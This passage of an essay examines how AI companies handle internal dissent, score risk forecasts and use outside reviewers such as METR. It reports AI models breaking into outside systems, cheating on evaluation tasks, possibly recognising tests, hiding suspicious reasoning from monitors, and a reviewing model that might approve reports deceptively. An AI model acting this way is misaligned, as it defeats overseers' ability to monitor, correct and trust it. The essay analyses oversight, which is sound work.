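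Nemeth's team also varied what the group knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. Even an advocate known to believe the assigned position helped less than a sincere dissenter. The assignment itself apparently weakened the effect, perhaps because people don't expect to change the mind of someone playing a role. In a companion study, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

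These were short laboratory exercises with no lives or money at stake, and they measured the thinking that dissent prompted more than the accuracy of a final estimate. An assigned critic can also be better than none. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found in 1986 that groups using a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. Members of the devil's advocate groups enjoyed the process less.

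A company that wants a critic should therefore look first for someone who already disagrees, and ask for that person's views. Anthropic's stress-testing team falls between an assigned critic and someone who already disagrees, because criticism is its job but nobody, as far as is known, tells it what to conclude. Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage report did not endorse every concern in the team's review, and said more discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements. Anthropic published both documents without waiting for a consensus, so readers could see arguments that further discussion might have removed. In 2026 Anthropic also asked the team to comment on whether the redactions in a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview were appropriate.

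### When more reports are good news

A company that starts to protect dissenters may soon receive more complaints and incident reports, and its executives may conclude that safety is getting worse. Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations, encountered this problem when she compared drug errors in eight hospital units for *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She found more errors in the better-run teams, although she had expected fewer. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, found that staff in the units with high rates were more willing to talk about mistakes. Edmondson concluded that these teams were probably detecting and reporting more of their errors.

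A team that makes 20 errors and reports 80% of them will record 16, while a team that makes 30 and reports 20% will record 6 and look much safer. Edmondson's result is only suggestive because it comes from eight units, and a rise in reports can also mean that more is going wrong.

A company can tell whether a rise in staff reports reflects more incidents or better reporting if it has another way of finding incidents. Suppose automatic monitoring finds 40 incidents in one year, of which staff had already reported 10, and 40 the next year, of which staff had reported 30. The number of incidents stayed about the same, and reports tripled because people became more willing to report or better at noticing. This comparison works only if the monitoring hasn't changed and doesn't depend on staff reports.

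Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed an embarrassing number of failures. The company's biological-weapons filters did not run for eleven months on conversations between its models and about 50,000 contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). thezvi had expected mistakes at least as bad, but said his favorable view of the report depended on the company not holding back something worse.

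In the worst of these failures, filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of Anthropic's training data were misconfigured for several generations of models. Dissent procedures could not have prevented this, because no one noticed the problem.

### The rules that cover AI companies

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or by name. They can choose among several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. The company promises to investigate, to protect the person who reported, and to update the board every quarter on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, one of the recipients must be a board member. The policy doesn't require this for reports about the chief executive. Anthropic also publishes a separate policy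 on noncompliance reports and retaliation.

A tester who disagrees with a risk estimate has to rely on the internal comments that go with each Risk Report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's policy doesn't require anyone to answer these comments. If 200 employees each made three, the directors would get 600 and might miss the one that mattered. Anthropic could fix much of this by asking each commenter for their own estimate of the risk and requiring the report's drafters to answer the commenters whose estimates are furthest from the published one.

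OpenAI's 2024 Raising Concerns Policy includes an anonymous hotline. Earlier that year, it emerged that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, and OpenAI dropped those terms. Its Preparedness Framework directs staff to the policy for concerns about violations of the framework or its implementation. Concerns about implementation might include a disputed estimate, but no one has to answer the dispute before a release. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mentions "employee escalation" only as a way to detect safety incidents. The same document commits the company to writing down why a model's risks are acceptable and what could make that justification fail, and this record would be a natural place to include dissent.

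Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a procedure for disagreeing with its safety judgments. Its staff can use the general complaint channels in Google's code of conduct, which prohibits retaliation.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer can't punish them for reporting a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. This covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors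 every quarter.

The definition of a protected employee is narrow, so an engineer who maintains servers and discovers that a safety monitor is broken might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects employees more broadly, but mainly when they report something they believe is illegal.

The European Union's code of practice asks companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". Its examples include letting staff challenge decisions about risk, giving assessors enough independence to be unbiased, and using anonymous surveys to check that people feel comfortable raising concerns. It also treats active use of internal reporting channels as a good sign, which fits Edmondson's finding. The code comes closer to protecting ordinary disagreement than SB 53 does, but its examples only illustrate what a company might do.

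Suppose a report puts a risk at 2%, a tester believes it is 10%, and the drafters followed every required step. Anthropic's noncompliance process would have nothing to investigate. To be protected under SB 53, the tester would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger, and it is unclear whether a disputed 10% would be enough. SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and an honest estimate of 2% would probably qualify. These rules therefore give the least coverage to the most common disagreement in a reporting chain, and some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have taken their worries to reporters instead.

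A right to record dissent doesn't have to include a right to stop the release. Karnofsky argues for Risk Reports that can't block anything, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* accepts that argument. It applies to objections too, since a tester who can't delay a launch has less to fear from colleagues who want it to go ahead. But the company should at least have to answer the objection before the release.

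### Claude's review of the Risk Report

The August report also contains criticism from an AI model. Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, code and Slack channels, and asked it whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes.

Claude first noted that it had a conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It found the section candid and largely faithful, but called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. A model may behave well on a test it has seen in training but not elsewhere. Finally, Claude objected that Anthropic had completely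 redacted an incident it considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, and argued that the company could have published a less specific account.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it published the report without doing so.

Claude also disclosed that the decision to raise the risk rating from "very low" to "low" had been "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Anthropic chose the higher rating, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower one. Readers did not learn how many people had disagreed or why. A short minority view from the losing side would have told them much more.

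Claude had some advantages as an investigator. It could compare the draft with what employees had written to one another, whereas METR reviewed the same section from outside. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Also, if a critic objects that a draft leaves out a document, anyone with access can check whether the document exists, so the objection doesn't depend on the critic's sincerity.

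Claude's agreement with the rest of the section is worth less. In *Section 4b*, hugobowne summarizes Anthropic's tests, which found that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, favored transcripts labeled as Claude's by less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. That makes crude favoritism less of a worry, but a model can be impartial about labels and still share its makers' blind spots. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* likewise notes that agreement between evaluators from the same model family may reflect shared assumptions.

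If Claude had hidden aims, it would have a reason to approve a report that found none, so its approval is least reliable in the case that matters most. Anthropic warns in its policy that once models can automate AI research, they might manipulate the evidence used to assess their safety. Claude's criticisms are better evidence than its praise, although a deceptive model could include a few minor complaints to seem independent.

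The review was closer to an assigned critic's work than to dissent, because Anthropic chose the reviewer, the question and the timing, and Claude had no career to risk. Claude also couldn't follow up after finishing the review, whereas an employee whose objection the company called fair but left largely unaddressed could appeal to the board, complain to a regulator or resign.

Anthropic could test how reliable such objections are by planting errors. Suppose it removes important facts from some passages of a draft, and the reviewer objects to 70% of those passages and to 10% of the sound ones. If 10% of passages normally leave out something important, a passage the reviewer objects to has a 44% chance of doing so, and a passage it doesn't object to has about a 4% chance. The company would also have to commit to printing the first review it ran, because a reviewer that needs only 24 minutes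 is easy to run again until it has no objections.

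## Scoring risk reports against what happened

When a tester records a risk of 10% and the published figure is 2%, the company has no way to choose between them. If someone later compares such estimates with what happened, the company can learn whose estimates to trust. A tester who expects this comparison also has a reason to give an honest estimate.

### The price of a small lie

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

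Suppose a tester believes there is a 10% chance that outsiders will break a new safeguard within three months. The expected loss from saying so is

0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.0900

If the tester says 2% instead, the expected loss is

0.1 × 0.98² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.0964

The difference, 0.0064, is the square of the gap between 10% and 2%. The same holds for any belief, so forecasters always expect their best score when they state what they think, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

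But a penalty of 0.0064 is small. If a company paid $10,000 for a perfect score and deducted in proportion to the loss, the lie would cost the tester $64 on average. To outweigh a career gain worth $5,000, the company would have to stake about $780,000 on this one forecast. Lies near a cutoff cost even less. If expensive safeguards apply above 20%, a tester who believes 22% and reports 19% expects to lose $9.

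Some other formulas penalize lies more heavily. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The same lie raises the expected loss by 26% under this score, compared with 7% under the Brier score, and anyone who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen gets an infinite loss. But under any smooth proper rule, the expected loss barely changes close to the true belief, so a small enough lie goes almost unpenalized. Scores alone probably can't make teams report honestly, but a company can use them to find out which teams' estimates tend to be too low.

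### The Soviet bonus formula

In the 1970s, Soviet planners tried to pay for honest forecasts of output. Martin Weitzman analyzed their formula in *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1976).

Planners gave a factory director a tentative target and a tentative bonus, and the director then forecast the factory's output. The bonus rose by β for each unit added to the forecast. At the end of the year, the bonus rose by α for each unit of output above the forecast or fell by γ for each unit below it, where α < β < γ.

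Take α, β and γ to be 1, 2 and 5 rubles per ton, and a director who knows the factory will make exactly 100 tons. Leaving out the fixed part of the bonus, the director gets:

| Forecast | Paid for the forecast | Adjustment afterward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 tons | 180 | +10 | 190 |
| 100 tons | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 110 tons | 220 | −50 | 170 |

Real directors are uncertain. Let *F* be the chance that output falls short of the forecast. Adding another ton to the forecast earns β. It costs α if output turns out higher than the forecast, because the ton no longer counts as a surplus, and γ if output turns out lower. The director should keep adding tons until the gain equals the expected cost:

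β = α(1 − *F*) + γ*F*, which gives *F* = (β − α)/(γ − α)

The best forecast is therefore a quantile of the director's beliefs, the level that the director thinks output has a chance *F* of falling below. With these numbers *F* is one quarter, so a director who thinks any output from 80 to 120 tons is equally likely should forecast 90. Planners who wanted the midpoint of the director's beliefs could have set γ at 3.

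A safety team could use the same formula for quantities, such as how many hours outside testers will need to break a filter. With coefficients of 1, 2 and 5, the team gets its best expected score by naming a number of hours that it thinks the filter has a three-in-four chance of outlasting. An executive would then know exactly how cautious the estimate was, which they couldn't learn from the word "conservative" alone.

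The formula stops working if this year's forecast affects next year's target, which is the ratchet effect again. Suppose planners raise next year's tentative target by half a ton for every ton a director adds to this year's forecast. The bonus pays only for forecasts above the target, so each added ton earns the director 2 rubles this year but costs 1 ruble next year. The director also gives up at least 1 ruble in surplus pay, so adding a ton is never worthwhile. A director who expects 80 to 120 tons will forecast 80, the lowest output that seems possible. A director who looks more than one year ahead has even more to lose by raising the forecast.

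An AI company could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose a team forecasts that a filter will hold for 40 hours, and it holds for 60. If the company then makes 60 hours the minimum for the next filter, the team will learn to build a worse filter or to keep quiet about a good one.

### Intelligence analysts and forecasting tournaments

Organizations that work in secret can score their forecasts. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes graded 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and the probabilities they gave were close to how often the events occurred. Senior analysts did better than junior ones.

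The analysts' main error was underconfidence, as when an analyst gives 80% to events that happen 90% of the time. It was worse on hard questions and on those that mattered more for policy. In an AI company, by contrast, the worry is that a report will be too reassuring. Mandel and Barnes could also correct much of the error afterward by shifting the stated probabilities, which is possible only when an organization has recorded them as numbers.

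The study can't show that scoring made the analysts accurate, since there was no comparable unit without scoring. The analysts also had no product to launch, so an AI company's testers might score much worse on questions that affect a release.

Psychologists long doubted that people judge better when they are held accountable for results. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found in 1996 that holding people accountable for how they reached a judgment could improve it, while holding them accountable for outcomes mostly added noise to their judgments. One explanation is that a person who fears a bad outcome tries harder without knowing what to do differently.

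Longer experience seems to change this. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, or both. The accuracy group forecast more accurately than the reasoning group, and the gap grew over time, but the reasoning group shared more useful knowledge with others. The group that answered for both was more accurate than the reasoning group and better at sharing knowledge than the accuracy group.

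The forecasting tournament is the better evidence for a company that plans to keep scoring for years, because the forecasters received results and could learn from them. But none of them had a boss who wanted a particular answer. For AI companies, holding testers accountable for both outcomes and procedure looks safest. If only outcomes counted, a tester could run a careless test and get lucky, while a tester judged only on procedure could follow every step and still report the wrong number.

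### Multiplying by the usual error

A company that has recorded the errors in its past estimates can correct the next one even if its staff don't become more honest. Planners of large projects call this reference class forecasting. They look at similar finished projects, work out how far each ran over its estimate, and raise the new estimate to match.

In 2004 Bent Flyvbjerg and the consulting firm COWI calculated such corrections for the British transport department. Rail planners willing to accept a 50% chance of an overrun were to add 40% to their estimate, and those willing to accept only a 20% chance were to add 57%. Reviewers soon applied the method to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had a base estimate of £255 million and had added a contingency that brought the total to about £320 million. The correction gave £357 million for a 50% chance of an overrun and £400 million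 for a 20% chance, so the promoters' contingency was smaller than the usual overrun on rail projects.

In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared reference class forecasting with common alternatives on real projects and found that it predicted both cost and time most accurately. Its accuracy depends on the bias staying the same size, and promoters who know that officials will add 57% can start from a lower figure. Finished projects have also been through the selection that Eliasson and Fosgerau described, so a correction based on them is too large for a proposal that has not yet been selected.

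An AI company could keep its own record of how long testers expected each filter to last and how long it did last. If filters had typically lasted half as long as expected, executives could halve the next estimate. But attackers change quickly, and a correction learned from human attackers would now be badly out of date. Anthropic built an automated system for breaking its biological-weapons filters and compared it with outsiders competing for rewards. Across 24 combinations of eight test questions and three generations of filter, the system beat the best human attack in 23 and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests ran for weeks or months.

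### When the lower number usually wins

Catastrophes are too rare for a company to learn much from their absence, but it can learn a good deal from many smaller events. Suppose a team gives each of 50 independent events a 2% chance. If the team is right, the probability that none happens is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If the true chance of each is 10%, that probability is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A clean record on all 50 is therefore about 70 times as likely if the team's figure is right. With a single event, the probabilities are 98% and 90%, so the company learns almost nothing from a clean record.

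The Brier score can even mislead over short periods. Someone who says 2% gets a better score than someone who says 10% whenever fewer than 6% of the events happen. When the true chance is 10%, this is how often the person who understates the risk comes out ahead:

| Events scored | Chance that saying 2% scores better than saying 10% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 50 | 11% |
| 100 | 6% |

A manager who praised or criticized testers after each forecast would reward the understatement nine times out of ten. Scores should therefore build up over many questions before anyone's pay or reputation depends on them.

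The 50 events also have to be reasonably independent. Suppose they come in five groups of ten, and each group shares a cause, such as one faulty monitor, so that either all ten events in a group happen or none do. The 50 forecasts then provide about as much evidence as five independent ones, and the chance of a clean record is 59% if the true risk is 10% and 90% if it is 2%.

A good record on smaller events doesn't prove that a team can judge the risk of a catastrophe. The team might forecast broken filters very well and know little about a model that hides its aims. A bad record would be more informative, because if a team understates risks it can check, executives have reason to distrust its estimate of a catastrophic risk it can't check.

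### Questions that will have answers

A risk report could include a page of dated forecasts alongside its overall judgment. The company would choose a judge for each question before anyone made a forecast.

| Subject | Example of a question | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Will any of our models enter an outside system without permission between January and March? | A reviewer who searches a fixed sample of transcripts a year later |
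| Threshold dates | By June 30, will a model meet the automated research threshold as worded today? | A panel chosen in advance |
| Safeguard failures | Will anyone get past the biological-weapons filter within 90 days of release? | The judges of the reward program |
| Later test results | Will a second team, with better tools, get a score at least 20% higher from this model? | The second team |

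Questions about incidents should be scored after a long wait, because a company may not notice an incident for months. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the company took about three months to notice an April case of its models breaking into outside systems. A forecast that this would not happen between April and June would have looked right on July 1 and wrong by the end of July. A company could score these questions after three months and again after a year, and publish both scores.

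Sources can disagree about when a company crossed a risk threshold, as they did about Anthropic in November 2026. Anthropic had said in its August report that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A day later, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from METR's wider investigation that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

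Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's technical document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, says the model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner notes that both statements can be true because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research as a whole.

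Someone who forecast in August that Anthropic would not meet its threshold by the end of the year could thus cite one document, and a critic could cite the other. The difficulty comes from the policy's wording, which covers a doubling in the pace of progress that the company observes *or expects*, so a judge would have to score the forecast against the company's own forecast. A question about observed progress, with the measure fixed in advance, would avoid this.

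Safeguard failures matter even when no harm follows. The fault that kept Anthropic's biological-weapons filters off for its contractors also turned off the logging of flagged traffic. According to The Next Web, Anthropic later had a Claude model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the model. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

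Anthropic revised its February rating for chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low" because the February report had not considered the contractors' platforms at all. It also concluded that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. If Anthropic had graded the report only on harm, the original rating would have passed.

A company could use such corrections to test whether its estimates are honest. If they are, later revisions should average about zero, because a team that can predict which way its estimate will move should have moved it already. The test has to use the average and not a count of rises and falls. An honest estimate of 2% might fall to 1% nine times in ten and rise to 11% the tenth time, so the average change is zero even though most revisions are downward. If the average revision over many estimates is clearly upward,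 the original estimates were too low.

Scoring risk reports against what happened requires numerical estimates. thezvi remarks that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definition, so the overall conclusion is a matter of feel. A move from "very low" to "low" might mean that the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold.

### Choosing questions one can't get wrong

A team that picks its own questions can earn an excellent score without skill. If it gives a 1% chance to each of 90 events that everyone knows won't happen, its average loss is 0.0001. If it also gives 2% to one real danger and that danger occurs, the average rises to only 0.011. A team that took on ten hard questions, each with a true chance of 30%, and honestly reported 30% for each would expect an average loss of 0.21 and look about twenty times worse.

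Teams should therefore answer the same questions before anyone compares their results, and someone outside the release team should write most of those questions. Reporting results by subject also helps, because one failure on biological weapons is then not lost among ninety easy successes.

Changing a definition can make a forecast easier to get right, just as choosing an easy question does. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic reported in August that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. A forecast made in February that no model would meet the threshold by August could therefore have been wrong under the old wording and right under the new one. thezvi worries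 that the new wording ignores other routes to a weapon, and expects companies to change or work around a threshold when a model that seems harmless technically crosses it. There can be good reasons to change a definition, but forecasts made before the change should still be scored under the old one.

The most damaging way for a team to improve its score is to look less carefully for incidents. A team that has forecast few incidents scores better if its monitoring misses them, so scoring could weaken the monitoring that supplies the outcomes. The people who search for incidents should therefore not be the ones who made the forecasts, and they should search the same number of transcripts whatever the team predicted. The company could also plant a few known failures to measure how many the searchers catch.

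### What Anthropic reviews, and what it doesn't have to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a clause titled "Review of past Risk Reports and decisions". Each new report has to cover noteworthy changes in safety practices since the last one, including temporary lapses, as well as changes to the company's safety goals and any goals it missed. It also has to cover decisions to use certain powerful models inside the company between reports, and whether those decisions still look reasonable given what the company has learned.

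The clause doesn't require Anthropic to grade its earlier risk estimates. Anthropic could have described the filter failure in August, as the clause requires, without revisiting February's "very low" rating. It deserves credit for correcting the rating, but a future executive under more pressure could leave a similar rating uncorrected and still comply with the policy. The policy's yearly third-party review wouldn't catch the omission, because it covers procedure, "not substantive outcomes".

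None of the changes Anthropic lists for versions 3.1 to 3.4 adds such a duty. Its October 2024 self-review had the same limit. In it, Anthropic disclosed where it had fallen short of its policy, including a set of evaluations completed three days late. It also admitted that it couldn't confidently predict how far a model could grow before reaching a dangerous threshold, and wrote that "quantitative predictions may become necessary". Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in February 2026 as documents that "quantify risk", but in August it still stated its main conclusions in words.

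There is a reasonable argument for describing the chance of a catastrophe in words, because a figure such as 0.3% would suggest a precision that nobody has, and readers might trust it too much. The argument is much weaker for a broken filter or a missed deadline, because a company can find out within months whether its figures were accurate.

The closest thing to a scorable forecast is in Anthropic's public list of safety goals. In February 2026, the company set out to build an internal method for breaking its filters that would do at least as well as all the participants in its reward program together, with a target date of January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording, which expresses "moderate confidence" that the company would succeed. The forecast would have been complete if it had included a percentage. Anthropic finished on October 6,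 so the Brier score is 0.16 if "moderate confidence" meant 60% and 0.04 if it meant 80%.

Other goals are harder to grade. Anthropic moved the deadline for an early phase of its experimental security projects from May 15 to September 30, and said in October that it had "broadly achieved" the main parts, though it had not focused on matching physical security. It also retired a goal on keeping its models in line with their published constitution, after doing some of the planned testing less extensively than intended. The company gave reasons for each change and left the record online, which is more than most organizations do with missed targets, but a scorer would still mark the May deadline as missed.

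In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund say that Anthropic will in effect be "grading its own homework", since it sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. They still came to see the goals and the Risk Reports as valuable. A short addition to the clause would meet part of their objection. Anthropic could list every dated forecast from the previous report with its outcome and score, and say whether it would now give the same ratings. Someone outside the company could settle disputed outcomes.

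Other companies have published less that anyone could score. When Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026, no other frontier company explained in a structured way why it had decided to proceed despite the risks. Neither OpenAI's Preparedness Framework nor Google DeepMind's published framework appears to require the company to score its earlier judgments. The European Union's code of practice calls for a company to update its report when it has reason to think its case for a model's safety no longer holds, but not to check how accurate its old estimates were.

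OpenAI had a good opportunity to score its risk reporting with Astra, because it concluded that the model had Critical cyber capability only 25 days after stating that it could not rule this out. But a tester who privately put the chance at 5% and one who put it at 95% could both have signed the first statement, so the outcome couldn't show which of them had understood the model.

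## Review by outsiders with inside access

Employees who make forecasts, score them or dissent all depend on the company. Outside reviewers are more independent, but how much more depends on who chooses and pays them. The best evidence comes from India, where researchers and a regulator changed who chose and paid the reviewers for a random half of the factories they studied.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

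Since 1996, many highly polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid an outside firm to measure its pollution, and the firm reported to both the plant and the regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could ban a firm that filed false readings.

Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost around 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) inferred in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors often did not take all the readings they reported.

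They tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. About half the plants carried on as before. Each of the others got an auditor chosen at random, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a fee from the plant. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, typically about ten days later. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their figures matched the engineers', ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

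Duflo and colleagues also sent engineers, unannounced, to some of the plants that had kept the old system, to check how honest ordinary auditors were. At these plants, 29% of audit readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit, often only just. The new system cut that rate by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad firms with good ones.

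Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were also the ones the regulator punished most severely. An accurate report gave these plants a reason to clean up because the regulator was likely to act on it.

Nobody can tell from the experiment which change mattered most, because the plants got them as a package. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. An auditor who wants the plant's business next year has a reason to be lenient even if someone occasionally checks the readings, and a well-paid auditor whom nobody checks could keep the fee and also take a bribe. The researchers found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself in the second year, but that evidence doesn't come from random assignment, and by then the auditors also had a year's experience of the checks.

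The old auditors were outsiders too, so being an outsider wasn't enough. Outside reviewers of AI companies work under something closer to the old system. The company chooses them and can decline to invite them back, and nobody routinely repeats their work. One difference is that METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so it has no fee to lose, though it could still lose access.

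### What METR received from Anthropic

A sabotage risk report argues that a model is unlikely to act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe, for example by undermining safety research or hiding flaws in code. METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in October 2025 and its report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Both times, METR read the unredacted report and draft criticism from Anthropic's own stress-testing team, and could ask the company's staff questions.

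For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic filled in a checklist of assumptions METR expected to rely on. One was that training had not taught the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. If training penalizes a model for writing down suspicious thoughts, the model may stop writing them down, and staff who monitor its reasoning will see nothing wrong. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

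This is a good example of an outside reviewer correcting optimistic bias in an AI risk report. The bias could have arisen without anyone lying. The first answer was convenient, and Anthropic looked harder only after an outsider asked.

METR had less success in checking the other answers, which it couldn't publish. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's responses, and Anthropic helped it look for volunteers, but it had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is very few. If 2% of employees know about a problem that the company has left out, interviewing one random employee has a 2% chance of reaching someone who knows, and interviewing 30 has a 45% chance.

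The second review took about three weeks. METR received a draft on February 11, 2026, asked more than two dozen questions and sent back its criticisms on February 25. Anthropic had revised the report by March 3, and METR updated its review the next day. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR rated 15 claims, agreeing with ten and mostly agreeing with four. It was uncertain about the remaining claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

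METR worried most that Opus 4.6 might recognize a test and behave better during it. METR also thought Anthropic had shown little about the upper limit of the model's abilities, because the company relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees. Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs of METR's tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although METR had not checked the two models in the same way.

| | Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Opus 4.6, March 2026 |
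|---|---|---|
| Significant issues | 6 in an earlier draft, 3 in the final review | 2 removed after Anthropic's revisions |
| Minor issues | 17 in an earlier draft, 9 in the final review | 6 removed after Anthropic's revisions |
| Anthropic's power over publication | A check for confidential information | Redactions and a general veto |
| What Anthropic changed | Nothing | METR reworded one minor issue |

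When a reviewer's list of objections shrinks, the company may have improved its report or the reviewer may have given way. METR made this easier to judge in March by publishing both versions of its review. It recommended that people read the earlier one, which covers the report as METR first received it. But METR also dropped or downgraded some objections because of information Anthropic gave it privately. For example, METR had wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused fewer requests to help with AI safety research than earlier models had, and Anthropic satisfied it with an explanation that readers can't see.

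Anthropic also told METR privately that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete suspicious side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

A reviewer who sees only what the company provides is unlikely to find what the company hasn't noticed. METR's March review missed the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found the break-in only in August, when it gathered raw transcripts for METR.

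### Four companies and a silent exit

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had decided which private facts it could disclose.

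None of the four had the right to approve that report. They received a draft a week before planned publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. This was an improvement on the veto Anthropic held over the sabotage review at about the same time.

But until a participant had approved the use of its private information, it could leave without public notice. That creates the same selection problem as the railways that governments never build. If the company with the worst findings leaves, its findings disappear from the results. The public report covers four companies, and readers can't tell whether a fifth started.

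METR acknowledged that it needs good relations with the companies, so it had a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it thought was hard to defend and not very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these choices is reasonable by itself, but they all favor the companies.

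### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. OpenAI named the first four organizations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
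| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks, starting in early December |

Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, Transluce can approach the committee directly, bypassing the executives whose release it might delay.

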